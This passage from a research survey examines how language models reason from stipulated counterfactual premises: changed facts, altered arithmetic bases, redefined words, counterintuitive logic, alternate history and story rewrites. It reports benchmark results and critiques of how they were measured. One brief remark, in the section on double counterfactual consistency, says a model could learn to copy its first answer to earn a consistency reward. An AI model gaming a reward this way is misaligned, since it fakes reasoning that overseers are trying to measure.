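A model may accept the name of a new prime minister more readily than the statement that Paris is in Italy. TRACK can't test this because all its updates are true. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a difference of this kind in Qwen3 models trained on new facts. When a model trained on the counterfactual claim that Japan's official language is Swedish wrote out its reasoning, it labelled the claim "fictional" and reverted to what it had learned earlier. Training on examples of reasoning helped with such facts, while training on answers alone was enough for realistic updates. But these models learned the new facts through training rather than from the prompt. If a prompt asks a model to suppose that Japan's official language is Swedish, the model can call this fictional and still reason from it.

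ReCoE, an older dataset from *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024), puts several false facts in the prompt. It has about 5,000 questions of six types. One question asks which ice hockey team has won more Stanley Cups, the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins. The dataset gives the real totals as six and five, and swapping the two teams' records reverses the answer. For questions about quantities, the researchers changed the numbers instead.

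The largest model was Tülu 33B, a 2023 model based on Meta's original LLaMA. The table shows how often it switched from the correct real-world answer to the counterfactual one when its prompt included the changed facts.

| Type | Example | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | Largest city in British Columbia | 82.4% | 73.3% |
| Comparative | Which of two teams has won more titles | 74.9% | 84.9% |
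| Counting | Number of Beethoven's symphonies | 23.1% | 55.9% |
| Sorting | Three cities in order of size | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Aggregation | Total states and provinces in three countries | 18.2% | 46.7% |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces one country has than another | 11.7% | 35.1% |

The two columns cover different sets of questions. The scores appear to count only questions that the model answered correctly before the change. For aggregation, that would be about 33 questions answered directly and 210 answered step by step. This may explain some of the difference between the columns.

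Averaged over the six types, the step-by-step score was 54.8% with the facts in the prompt and 12.5% after fine-tuning on them. To explain the gap, Hua and colleagues split success into two parts:

P(new answer | question) = P(new facts | question) × P(new answer | question, new facts)

Success depends on the chance of recalling the new facts and the chance of reasoning correctly from them. Smaller fine-tuned models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had learned most of the new facts individually, and their answers followed from their reasoning more than 80% of the time. But the facts they recalled while reasoning were usually not the new ones. Putting the new facts in the prompt removes most of the recall problem but doesn't improve the reasoning. Even then, Tülu 33B sorted only a third of the lists correctly.

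More recent models also do worse when every link in a chain is counterfactual. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, took questions with two to four hops and had a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs with a fictional entity at every step. They then added paragraphs for false chains, each of which leaves the right one at a different hop. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected answer exactly on 59.1% of questions with the real paragraphs, 50.9% with the fictional ones and 47.7% with the false chains added. (Another table in the paper gives 44.3% for the last condition.)

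Yun and colleagues take the first drop as a sign that models have difficulty overriding memory. But memory can help a model answer from the real paragraphs, so some of the drop may come from losing that help. GPT-4o's score with the false chains fell from 43.8% on two-hop questions to 31.9% on four-hop questions, and Gemini's fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. The questions with more hops also came with more false chains, so the number of hops may not be the only cause of the decline. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, so none of these questions required a model to combine a premise with something it remembered.

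*MemoReason* varied how much of a document was fictitious. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 92.3% when every name, number and date was replaced. But accuracy was lowest when about half of them were replaced, and partly recovered as the rest were. The half-altered documents still mentioned real people and places, so a model's memorized facts about them could contradict the text. This suggests that a premise that changes a few facts about real things can be harder to follow than an entirely invented world.

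In that study, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a reasoning question wrong in a fully altered document, it gave the original document's answer only 2.0% of the time. But a question about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall Apollo, so the old answers might appear more often with half-altered documents.

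## Changed rules, definitions and logical premises

A prompt can change a rule instead of a fact. The Eiffel Tower question requires only one use of the premise that Paris is in Italy. If a prompt asks for arithmetic in base 9, the model must apply the unfamiliar rule at every step, and it may fall back on base 10 at any of them. A single lapse can make the final answer wrong.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the places stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. The table shows 27 and 62 added in base 9, first correctly and then with one mistake.

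| Place | Correct | With one slip |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 + 2 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 | Write 9, carry nothing |
| Nines | 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 | 2 + 6 makes eight: write 8 |
| Eighty-ones | Write the carried 1 | |
| Answer | 100 | 89 |

The only mistake is in the ones column. The second column follows the rules of base 9, but its digit is also wrong because the carry is missing. The result is the base-10 answer, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

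If a model applies a changed rule correctly with probability p at each of n independent steps, it gets the whole calculation right with probability pⁿ. If p is 90%, this probability is 81% for two steps and 66% for four.

### Reasoning or reciting

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models on familiar tasks with altered rules, including two-digit addition in five bases. To check that a model understood the base, they also asked it for the whole number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

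| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, direct | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but not add in it, so few of its errors came from misunderstanding the instruction. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied partly on procedures it had memorised for common cases.

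Accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 32.2% of three-digit and 14.6% of four-digit additions right in base 9, compared with 87.1% and 83.4% in base 10. The two-digit score implies a success rate of about 62% per column, from which the formula predicts 24% for three digits and 15% for four. In base 11, accuracy on four-digit sums fell to 8.9%, well below the predicted 32%, so the steps were probably not independent.

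With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on two-digit sums in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. It could evidently follow the rule much better than its score without them reflected, though it still made more errors than in base 10.

Other altered rules lowered GPT-4's accuracy by very different amounts. These scores are for step-by-step reasoning:

| Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
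|---|---|---|
| Python programs count list positions from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Compass directions are rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| The premises of an argument contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make the two versions of every task equally hard. For instance, sums in base 9 tend to have slightly more digits. They also did not test people, though they expect people could adapt given enough time. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

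### Redefined symbols and words

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, included a redefinition task by Xudong Shen. In one prompt, π is redefined as 462 and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. Shen hypothesized that larger models are more confident in the usual meanings and so have more difficulty overriding them.

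*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the smallest model in every family tested beat chance. But the largest models in more than half of the families scored at or below chance, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest in the study.

The trend may not continue indefinitely. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a follow-up study that tested the contest's tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Its explanation for performance that falls and then recovers is that such tasks contain an easier, distracting task, which a large enough model can learn to ignore. Here the distracting task would be answering from the usual meaning of π.

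Scores from 2026 are consistent with a recovery, at least for the strongest models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 redefinition items from the contest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. Without the redefinitions, both OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions had overridden their default answers.

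Most of Wu and Xiao's own questions are about what follows from a definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question is whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list. It doesn't have to, because the definition excludes that name.

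They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, partly by giving new meanings to common words. On 456 questions about these terms, GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 18.2% without definitions to 1.8% with short explanations based on them, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 28.5% to 2.9%. On these questions, both models could work out the consequences of an unfamiliar meaning once they were given it.

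Results on real contracts were less clear. Supplying the definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 78.7% to only 84.0%. It corrected 163 answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, supplying the original definitions raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, because a language model wrote both the questions and the answer key. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Two checking models had disagreed on most of the 27, so the overall share of bad questions is probably lower.

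Stringli and colleagues (2025) studied redefined constants and units of measurement. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as another case in which larger models do worse. Redefining a unit, like placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, may leave it unclear what else changes. If a minute has 100 seconds, an hour could have 6,000 seconds, or it could still have 3,600 and last 36 of the new minutes.

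A later sentence can also weaken a definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested 870 redefinitions on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024. In one, the model had to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. When an ordinary sentence about a mouse came between the redefinition and the sentence to be completed, "mouse" was again the more likely completion.

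Goworek and Dubossarsky interpret this as the model weighing the instruction against later evidence. But the return to "mouse" isn't clearly a mistake, because the instruction is about how to read the word "letter" and doesn't rule out using the word "mouse" for a mouse.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic requires a similar separation from ordinary knowledge. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not they are true in fact. Here is an example:

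If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. Some aircraft are not planes. Are there any cars that aren't vehicles?

The premises imply that the answer is yes, although in reality every car is a vehicle. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek repeatedly answered no. It answered yes when "cars" and "vehicles" were swapped, which kept yes as the valid answer but also made it true in reality.

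The example comes from *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), which introduces CounterLogic, a benchmark designed to separate validity from truth. CounterLogic has 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine forms of argument. In the table, p, q, r and s stand for whole statements.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q | Not p |
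| Hypothetical syllogism | If p then q; if q then r | If p then r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; not p | q |
| Constructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or r | q or s |
| Destructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; not q or not s | Not p or not r |
| Bidirectional dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or not s | q or not r |
| Commutation | p | q or p |
| Material implication | If p then q | Not p or q |

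(The name "commutation" suggests that the premise in that row should be "p or q", but the paper gives only p.)

The statements come from ten sets of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Some state the real relation ("All cats are felines") and others contradict it ("Some cats are not felines"). Half of the arguments are valid, and half have content that agrees with common knowledge. GPT-4o then reworded the problems so that models couldn't simply recognise the textbook forms.

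The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on CounterLogic and five other datasets. They told the models to judge only whether the conclusion followed and to reason step by step. Average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with what the models knew and 58% when it conflicted. Averaging the published scores over the 11 models gives these results for each dataset:

| Dataset | Agrees with knowledge | Conflicts | Gap in points |
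|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 95.7% | 68.5% | 27 |
| LogicBench | 81.5% | 63.7% | 18 |
| FOLIO | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3% | 19.1% | 13 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6% | 71.3% | 4 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9% | 54.7% | 4 |

The 14-point gap therefore comes mostly from the other datasets. Four of them, all except CounterLogic and Hierarchical Syllogisms, had no labels showing which content conflicted with knowledge, so the researchers used the models' own judgements of what was true. In KNOT, this gave about 15 conflicting problems for every one that agreed.

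These scores also cover only valid arguments. A model that rejects any false-sounding conclusion would lose points here but gain points on invalid arguments with false conclusions. The gap is good evidence of a bias towards believable conclusions, but it doesn't measure how much less accurate a model is on hypothetical problems in general.

### Length and negation

Joishy and colleagues lengthened arguments by replacing "if p then q" with a chain such as "if p then x, and if x then q". Accuracy on CounterLogic did not fall much as the chains grew, and the gap did not widen. They conclude that the models weren't losing track of long deductions.

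But every inserted statement was true, so lengthening a chain added ordinary steps without making every step conflict with what the model knew. In base-9 addition, by contrast, each new column gives the model another chance to revert to base 10. So the result doesn't show that a model can keep to a strange rule through many steps.

The form of the argument mattered more. The gap exceeded 30 points on disjunctive syllogisms and destructive dilemmas, which both involve negation, but was small on modus ponens and hypothetical syllogisms. Accuracy averaged about 84% on forms without negation and 74% on forms with it.

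Joishy and colleagues describe the gap as universal across the nine forms, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of only 4 points. If two forms have gaps above 30 and all nine count equally, scores on the other seven must average about 3 points higher with the conflicting content. Negation may therefore account for much of the difficulty on this benchmark.

On the simplest arguments, some reasoning models scored almost the same whether the content agreed or conflicted with their knowledge. On Hierarchical Syllogisms, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% in both cases, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 87.9% when the content agreed and 28.0% when it conflicted. But o3-mini had gaps of about 15 points between the two cases on FOLIO and LogicBench.

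### Belief bias and a remedy

People have a similar tendency, called belief bias, to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. In work first released in 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues found that content affects language models in human-like ways. Joishy and colleagues found that models did best on syllogisms that agreed with the models' knowledge, worse when random strings replaced the nouns, and worst when the content conflicted with that knowledge.

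The similarity doesn't show that people and models make these errors for the same reason, and Joishy and colleagues caution against that conclusion. It did suggest a remedy to them, because people can reason better when they separate what they believe from what follows. Their method, Flag & Reason, has two turns:

1. Ask whether the conclusion is factually correct, with "yes" or "no" as the only permitted answers.
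2. In the same conversation, present the argument and ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of their truth.

For the question about cars, the model would first say that "some cars aren't vehicles" is false. It would then judge whether that conclusion still follows from the premises.

The paper reports that this cut the average gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, though the remaining gap is nearly 8 points when calculated from its published scores. Almost all of the reduction came from Hierarchical Syllogisms, where the gap fell from 27 to 11 points, and LogicBench, where it fell from 18 to 1. The gap stayed at about 15 points on FOLIO and changed by no more than about a point on the other three datasets.

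Results also differed between models. GPT-4o's accuracy on Hierarchical Syllogisms rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. When the researchers put both questions in a single prompt, the average benefit disappeared.

They argue that the first turn makes a model set its beliefs aside before it reasons. They found that after the first question, the models recalled facts less and expressed less uncertainty in their written reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that has already called the conclusion false is less likely to read the second question as another request for the truth.

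### Writing the rules as code

A different notation might reduce interference from the usual meanings of familiar words. Xu and colleagues tested this with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks of text to rewrite the rules. "Wall is stop" makes walls solid, while "wall is you" lets the player control the walls. The researchers use "semantic inertia" for a model's tendency to follow a word's usual meaning when a stated rule contradicts it.

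They gave models 45 game situations and compared the probabilities of two kinds of next move:

ΔP = P(move that follows the stated rule) − P(move that fits the usual meaning)

A negative score means that the model favored the usual meaning. When the rules were in English, Llama 3 70B scored −0.18, worse than the 8B version. When the rules were written as code, it scored +0.29, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The experiment tested only Llama 3, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show whether leading 2026 models have the same problem.

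Xu and colleagues conclude that code separates the rules from the associations of ordinary words. But the code prompt may also have been clearer, because it specifies what the rule does to each object, while "The Wall is You" makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know the game. A fuller English explanation might have narrowed the gap.

Models also have trouble when the conventions of code change. GPT-4's score on Python programs fell by almost 50 points when list positions started at 1 instead of 0. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), a program swaps the names of two standard functions, "print", which displays something, and "len", which gives its length. Displaying the length of x then requires len(print(x)). Large models tended to choose the usual print(len(x)), and the tendency to choose such conventional code grew with model size.

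Xu and colleagues also trained models to translate the game's rules into code. Each pair of training examples had the same map but contradictory rules, such as "wall is stop" and "wall is pass" (which lets the player walk through walls), so a model could produce the right program for both only by using the stated rule. A separate search program then used the code to plan moves. The researchers report that this approach was faster and more accurate than methods that write, test and repair a program during play.

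## Whether a model's answers describe one consistent world

Most tests of propagation score each answer separately, so a model can do well on them and still give answers that couldn't all be true together. The problem is clear when the stipulated fact changes a historical event, because one event can affect many later ones.

At the Battle of Sedan in September 1870, Prussia and its German allies defeated France and captured the French emperor, Napoleon III. Suppose a prompt stipulates that France won. The table shows the real history, two histories that fit the premise, and an invented example of a partial update.

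| Question | Real history | France goes on to win the war | France loses the war later | Partial update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won at Sedan? | Prussia and its allies | France | France | France |
| Did Prussia capture Napoleon III there? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who won the war? | Prussia and its allies | France | Prussia and its allies | France |
| Who got Alsace in the peace treaty? | Germany | France kept it | Germany | Germany |
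| Which country was Strasbourg in in 1900? | Germany | France | Germany | Germany |
| Who was France's head of state in 1872? | President Adolphe Thiers | Napoleon III | President Adolphe Thiers | President Adolphe Thiers |

In the last column, the model reverses the outcomes of the battle and the war but keeps the original treaty, border and office-holder. Each answer appears in one of the two consistent histories, so each is defensible by itself. Together, they describe a history in which France wins the war but cedes Alsace to the side it defeated and replaces its victorious emperor with a president.

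Marking the answers one at a time could favour the inconsistent set. If the answer key assumed that France later lost the war, the partial update would score five out of six, while the consistent history in which France wins would score only two.

### Average accuracy and joint coherence

Suppose a tester asks n questions about a premise, and pᵢ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly. Its average accuracy is

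(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Joint coherence is the probability that all the model's answers about a premise fit together. Answers fit together if they could all be true in one world where the premise holds and the facts it doesn't affect stay the same. If the premise allows only one right answer to each question, the answers fit together only when all of them are right.

Comparing a model's answers two at a time can miss contradictions. "France won the war", "the winner of the war got Alsace" and "Germany got Alsace" can't all be true, although any two of them can.

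GPT-3's results on RippleEdits show how far the two measures could differ. When Cohen and colleagues put changed facts about popular subjects in the prompt, the model scored 31.0%, 86.1%, 65.6% and 83.8% on four criteria and 100% on the other two, for an average of 77.7%. Suppose that each score were the chance of passing a single test. If the successes were independent, the chance of passing all six would be

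0.310 × 0.861 × 0.656 × 0.838 × 1 × 1 = 0.147,

or about 15%. Without assuming independence, the joint rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 31%. It can't exceed 31%, because the model can't pass all the tests more often than it passes the hardest one. It could be zero because the failure rates add up to 133.5%, which is enough for every premise to have at least one failure.

This is an illustration, not a measurement, because each criterion had its own questions, and many changed facts had several questions for one criterion and none for another. The popular subset, for example, had only one preservation question for every two changed facts, so at least half of those facts had none.

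A direct measurement would also depend on whether the tester asks the questions in separate conversations or in a single one. A model might say that France wins the war in one conversation and loses it in another, even if each answer is sensible by itself. In a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep to them, which should make consistency easier, but it might also keep to an early mistake.

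### Alternate history

Counterfactual history often focuses mainly on later consequences. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), for example, serious work on a Confederate victory in the American Civil War tries to explain the diplomatic, political and economic forces that shaped the following decades.

There is little controlled evidence on how well language models give answers that describe one consistent world. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' set of 220 hypothetical questions, 79 of which concern history, politics, culture or society. However, it grades essays rather than answers to a fixed list of questions about later treaties, borders and office-holders.

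On those 79 history questions, GPT-5.5 scored 57.4 out of 100 for the causal links in its essays, compared with 72.8 on scientific and technical questions. A prompt designed to encourage causal reasoning raised the history score to 68.3 but lowered the scientific and technical score to 64.0. So the weaker history result may partly reflect how the model wrote its essays, not just what it could work out.

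Neither half of the grading separately measures whether a model's claims are consistent with one another. One checklist criterion covers contradictions, but it also covers several other qualities. In a worked example, the judge, GPT-5.4, graded an essay on what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. It found no obvious contradictions but gave the essay only 5 out of 10 on this criterion, deducting points for broad claims and for leaving out comparisons such as the Soviet Union's women pilots.

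The same six models did much better on IfQA, the older set of hypothetical questions with short answers. They matched an accepted answer on 89.7–93.0% of questions, about twice GPT-3's best rate in 2023. These public questions may have been in the recent models' training data, and short answers leave little room for contradictions.

### Stipulated dates and anachronisms

A date can be a premise too. If a user asks for a letter dated 1884, the date limits which inventions the letter's writer can mention, who can be in office and which events the writer can know about.

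*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a simple test of this ability. It asks whether one president could have met another, or could have used a certain invention while in office. The answer depends on whether two periods overlap, which they do if

the later start date ≤ the earlier end date.

Abraham Lincoln's presidency ended in 1865, and Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, so Lincoln couldn't have used one as president. Everything mentioned in a convincing letter from 1884 has to pass a similar check.

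Studies of models imitating historical writing mostly measure how authentic the text seems. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that telling leading models to write as if they lived in the past was enough to produce convincing text. Readers could still distinguish a fine-tuned model's output from real historical prose. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided later ideas but was less fluent.

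More recent models do better. When a prompt asks GPT-6 to write something from 1884, a judge usually dates the result to within four years of that date, according to *Chronologic* (2026). But the model exaggerates how the period differed from ours. Its characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real writing of the time would not, and its women can be excessively pious. This resembles over-propagation, since the model changes more than the date requires.

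### Rewriting a story after one change

In fiction, a tester can change an event without contradicting any real fact. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TimeTravel dataset, which does this. Each item has a five-sentence story and a new second sentence that contradicts the old one. The task is to rewrite the last three sentences to fit the new one, with as few changes as possible.

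In one story, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire and gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater makes more sense than a cape, but he should still love Halloween. The task therefore tests whether a model changes the details that depend on the costume and keeps the rest.

Paid workers wrote nearly 30,000 new endings. Others used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate the endings from 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. The table compares two versions of the medium-sized GPT-2 with the human writers.

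| Writer | Stays close to the old plot | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on ordinary stories | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 trained on human rewrites | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| People | 2.55 | 2.52 |

The first version of GPT-2 was not given the old ending, so it tended to invent a new plot, while the second was given the old ending and often copied it. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a football match, and the changed sentence has him learning the guitar instead. The second version wrote that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song" and apologised to "the other person", although no one else was in the song.

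This copying differs from returning to a remembered fact, because the old ending was in the prompt. The results are dated, but they show a problem with automatic scoring that could also affect newer models. One common measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences a rewrite shares with human rewrites. Good rewrites keep most of the old ending, so copying all of it also scores well. The versions trained on human rewrites scored 77–80, while people scored 65. Across the rated endings, BLEU scores correlated with staying close to the old plot (0.68), and weakly and negatively with reflecting the change (−0.18).

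### Finding plot holes

Another way to test for consistency is to ask models to find contradictions in a story. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that must be false given everything else in the story and what readers take for granted. In the partial update about Sedan, the statement that Germany got Alsace would be such an error.

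We can use the definition to find a contradiction, but not always to tell which statement is wrong. For example, the Sherlock Holmes stories put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, so each statement counts as an error given the other.

To create plot holes, the researchers used the following procedure:

1. Divide a published short story into three acts.
2. Choose a fact from the first act that matters moderately to the rest.
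3. Have a language model rewrite the story as if that fact were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Have a model, and then human reviewers, check that the result contains a contradiction.

The third step itself requires propagation. If the changed fact is a character's nationality, for instance, the character's name might have to change too. The reviewers accepted about 70% of the stories they checked, and the researchers combined the 207 accepted stories with 207 unaltered ones.

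On a sample of 50 stories, nine English students correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them on the full set, while GPT-4o reached 64% and OpenAI's o1 about 70%. Guessing would give 50%. All these models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. On stories nearly four times as long, most models did little better than guessing.

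A program that only looked for pairs of contradictory sentences almost never located the errors correctly, because the rest of a story can reconcile two sentences that seem to conflict. The language models made similar mistakes, treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or objecting to magic in a fairy tale. The second mistake ignores genre conventions, which Friend argues are part of what readers bring to a story.

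Ahuja and colleagues also had models retell the fairy tales in a modern setting. This amounts to a stipulated premise with many consequences, and some retellings contained partial updates. In one kind of error, a horse talked to its owner in the modern world and nobody seemed surprised. (A writer could do this deliberately, but then the story would need to establish that horses can talk.)

The best detector flagged errors in 14% of the original tales and in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. The detector was right about three quarters of the time on the main test. Because it misses some errors and flags others that aren't there, these figures aren't true error rates, but it did flag a larger share of every model's retellings than of the originals.

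### Contradictions in stories that models write

When a model writes a story from scratch, it has to stay consistent with facts it made up itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction it found. The table shows results for five models from 2024 and 2025.

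| Model | Average words per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 | 0.38 |

The share of stories with any contradiction can't be higher than the average number of contradictions per story, which the last column shows. At least 91% of GPT-5's stories therefore had no detected contradiction, compared with at least 63% of Claude's. The figure for GPT-4o was also at least 91%, but its stories were only about a seventh as long as GPT-5's.

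Measuring contradictions per 10,000 words can make longer stories look more consistent. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories than in shorter ones, and notes that a long story can have a low error rate despite containing a few errors. One contradiction makes a story inconsistent at any length, but the rate is 3.3 per 10,000 words in a 3,000-word story and 0.8 in a 12,000-word one.

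The most common contradictions involved factual details or the order of events. Errors about the story's world (its rules, social norms and geography) were less common for every model in the table. One such error is an anachronism in a story set in nineteenth-century London, where Lady Emily takes out her iPhone and posts on Instagram.

The counts depend on which passages o4-mini flagged and how it interpreted them. Li and colleagues give the example of a shy student who confidently addresses her class as an error, but her classmates are "completely surprised", so the story presents her confidence as out of character. Comparing passages in pairs could also miss contradictions that involve three or more statements.

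### Changing a premise and changing it back

Checking a set of answers usually requires an answer key or a judge. *Better Think Thrice* proposes a test that needs neither, called double counterfactual consistency. The model works through three steps:

1. Answer an ordinary question.
2. Write a change to the question's premise and answer the changed question.
3. Write a second change that undoes the first, and answer again.

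The third question should be equivalent to the first, so the model passes if it gives the same answer to both. The share of questions it passes is its consistency score. Applied to the Eiffel Tower's country, the test would give these results:

| Model's behaviour | Original question | Paris moved to Italy | Paris moved back to France | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagates and restores correctly | France | Italy | France | Pass |
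| Fails to drop the premise | France | Italy | Italy | Fail |
| Wrongly remembers that the tower is in Brussels | Belgium | Belgium | Belgium | Pass |
| Ignores every premise | France | France | France | Pass |

The test detects when a premise still affects answers after the prompt has withdrawn it, and when a model fails to write a proper reversal. The researchers intend a consistently wrong model to pass, because they want to measure reasoning separately from factual accuracy.

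The last row is a more serious problem for measuring propagation. The paper argues that returning to the original answer depends on handling the second question correctly, but the score compares only the first and third answers. A tester could also require the second answer to change, but would then need to know which answers the premise should affect. The method was designed to work without an answer key.

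Passing the test on several questions wouldn't show that the answers are consistent with each other under the premise either. A model could give the inconsistent answers about Sedan, then return to the real history and pass on all six questions.

The experiments tested small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on mathematics problems and short Python programs, not facts about the world. On school mathematics problems, most of the models had higher accuracy than consistency, while on the programs consistency was generally higher. In one failure, Llama 3.2 3B repeated its first change instead of undoing it. Some failures may only be differences in format, because the scoring compared answers as text and could count two ways of writing the same number as different.

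In the standard version, the model produces all three steps in one continuous response, so its first answer is still in context when it gives the third, and it could pass by copying. The researchers noticed this risk when they used consistency as a training reward, since a model could learn to repeat its first answer without reasoning about the change. Running the steps separately and passing on only the previous answer would prevent direct copying but require more compute.

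The researchers also used the test to select responses by having a model retry until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. Retrying improved accuracy on altered mathematics problems for most models, although the worked examples in the prompt hurt the Qwen models on one type of problem. On altered programs, it helped the Llama models but made some others worse.

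## How stipulated facts fade over long contexts and many turns

A user might stipulate at the start of a conversation that Paris is in Italy, then ask 50 messages later which country the Louvre is in. If the model answers "France", it may no longer be able to state the premise, or it may still be able to state it but no longer apply it to the museum.

Repeating the premise should help a model that can't state it, but a model that can state it but doesn't apply it may need help connecting it to the question. Most evidence on both problems is indirect because researchers studying long contexts have mainly tested ordinary facts, instructions, tasks and opinions rather than counterfactual premises.

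### An experiment to separate the two losses

A direct test would put the premise in the first message, add other text, and then ask one of two questions:

- Statement: "Which country did I say Paris is in?"
- Consequence: "Which country is the Louvre in?"

The first message should also tell the model to keep to the premise for the whole conversation. Without that instruction, "France" would be a sensible reply to a user who has moved on to planning a real holiday, because that user probably wants the real answer.

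Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, because asking where the user put Paris refers back to the premise and could affect later answers. The tester should also vary the distance d (the number of tokens between premise and question) separately from the number of turns n. For example, 16,000 tokens could come from one pasted document or 40 short exchanges.

Let S(d, n) be the share of right answers to the statement question and C(d, n) the share for the consequence question. Models don't always propagate a premise even when they have just read it, so there will be a gap between S and C from the start. The loss of application is the growth in that gap:

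L(d, n) = [S(d, n) − C(d, n)] − [S(0, 1) − C(0, 1)]

Suppose that immediately after the premise, the model gets 99% of statement questions and 85% of consequence questions right, and that 16,000 tokens later it gets 96% and 50% right. Its accuracy on statement questions has fallen by only 3 points, but the gap between the two accuracies has grown from 14 to 46 points, so L is 32 points.

The experiment needs several controls:

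| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| No premise | Whether the model knows where the Louvre is |
| An invented fact that contradicts nothing | How much is lost without competition from memory |
| Added text that never mentions France or Italy | Whether later mentions of the real countries cause the loss |
| Premise repeated just before the question | Whether the model can still apply it in a long conversation |
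| A question about Marseille | Whether the model moves too much |

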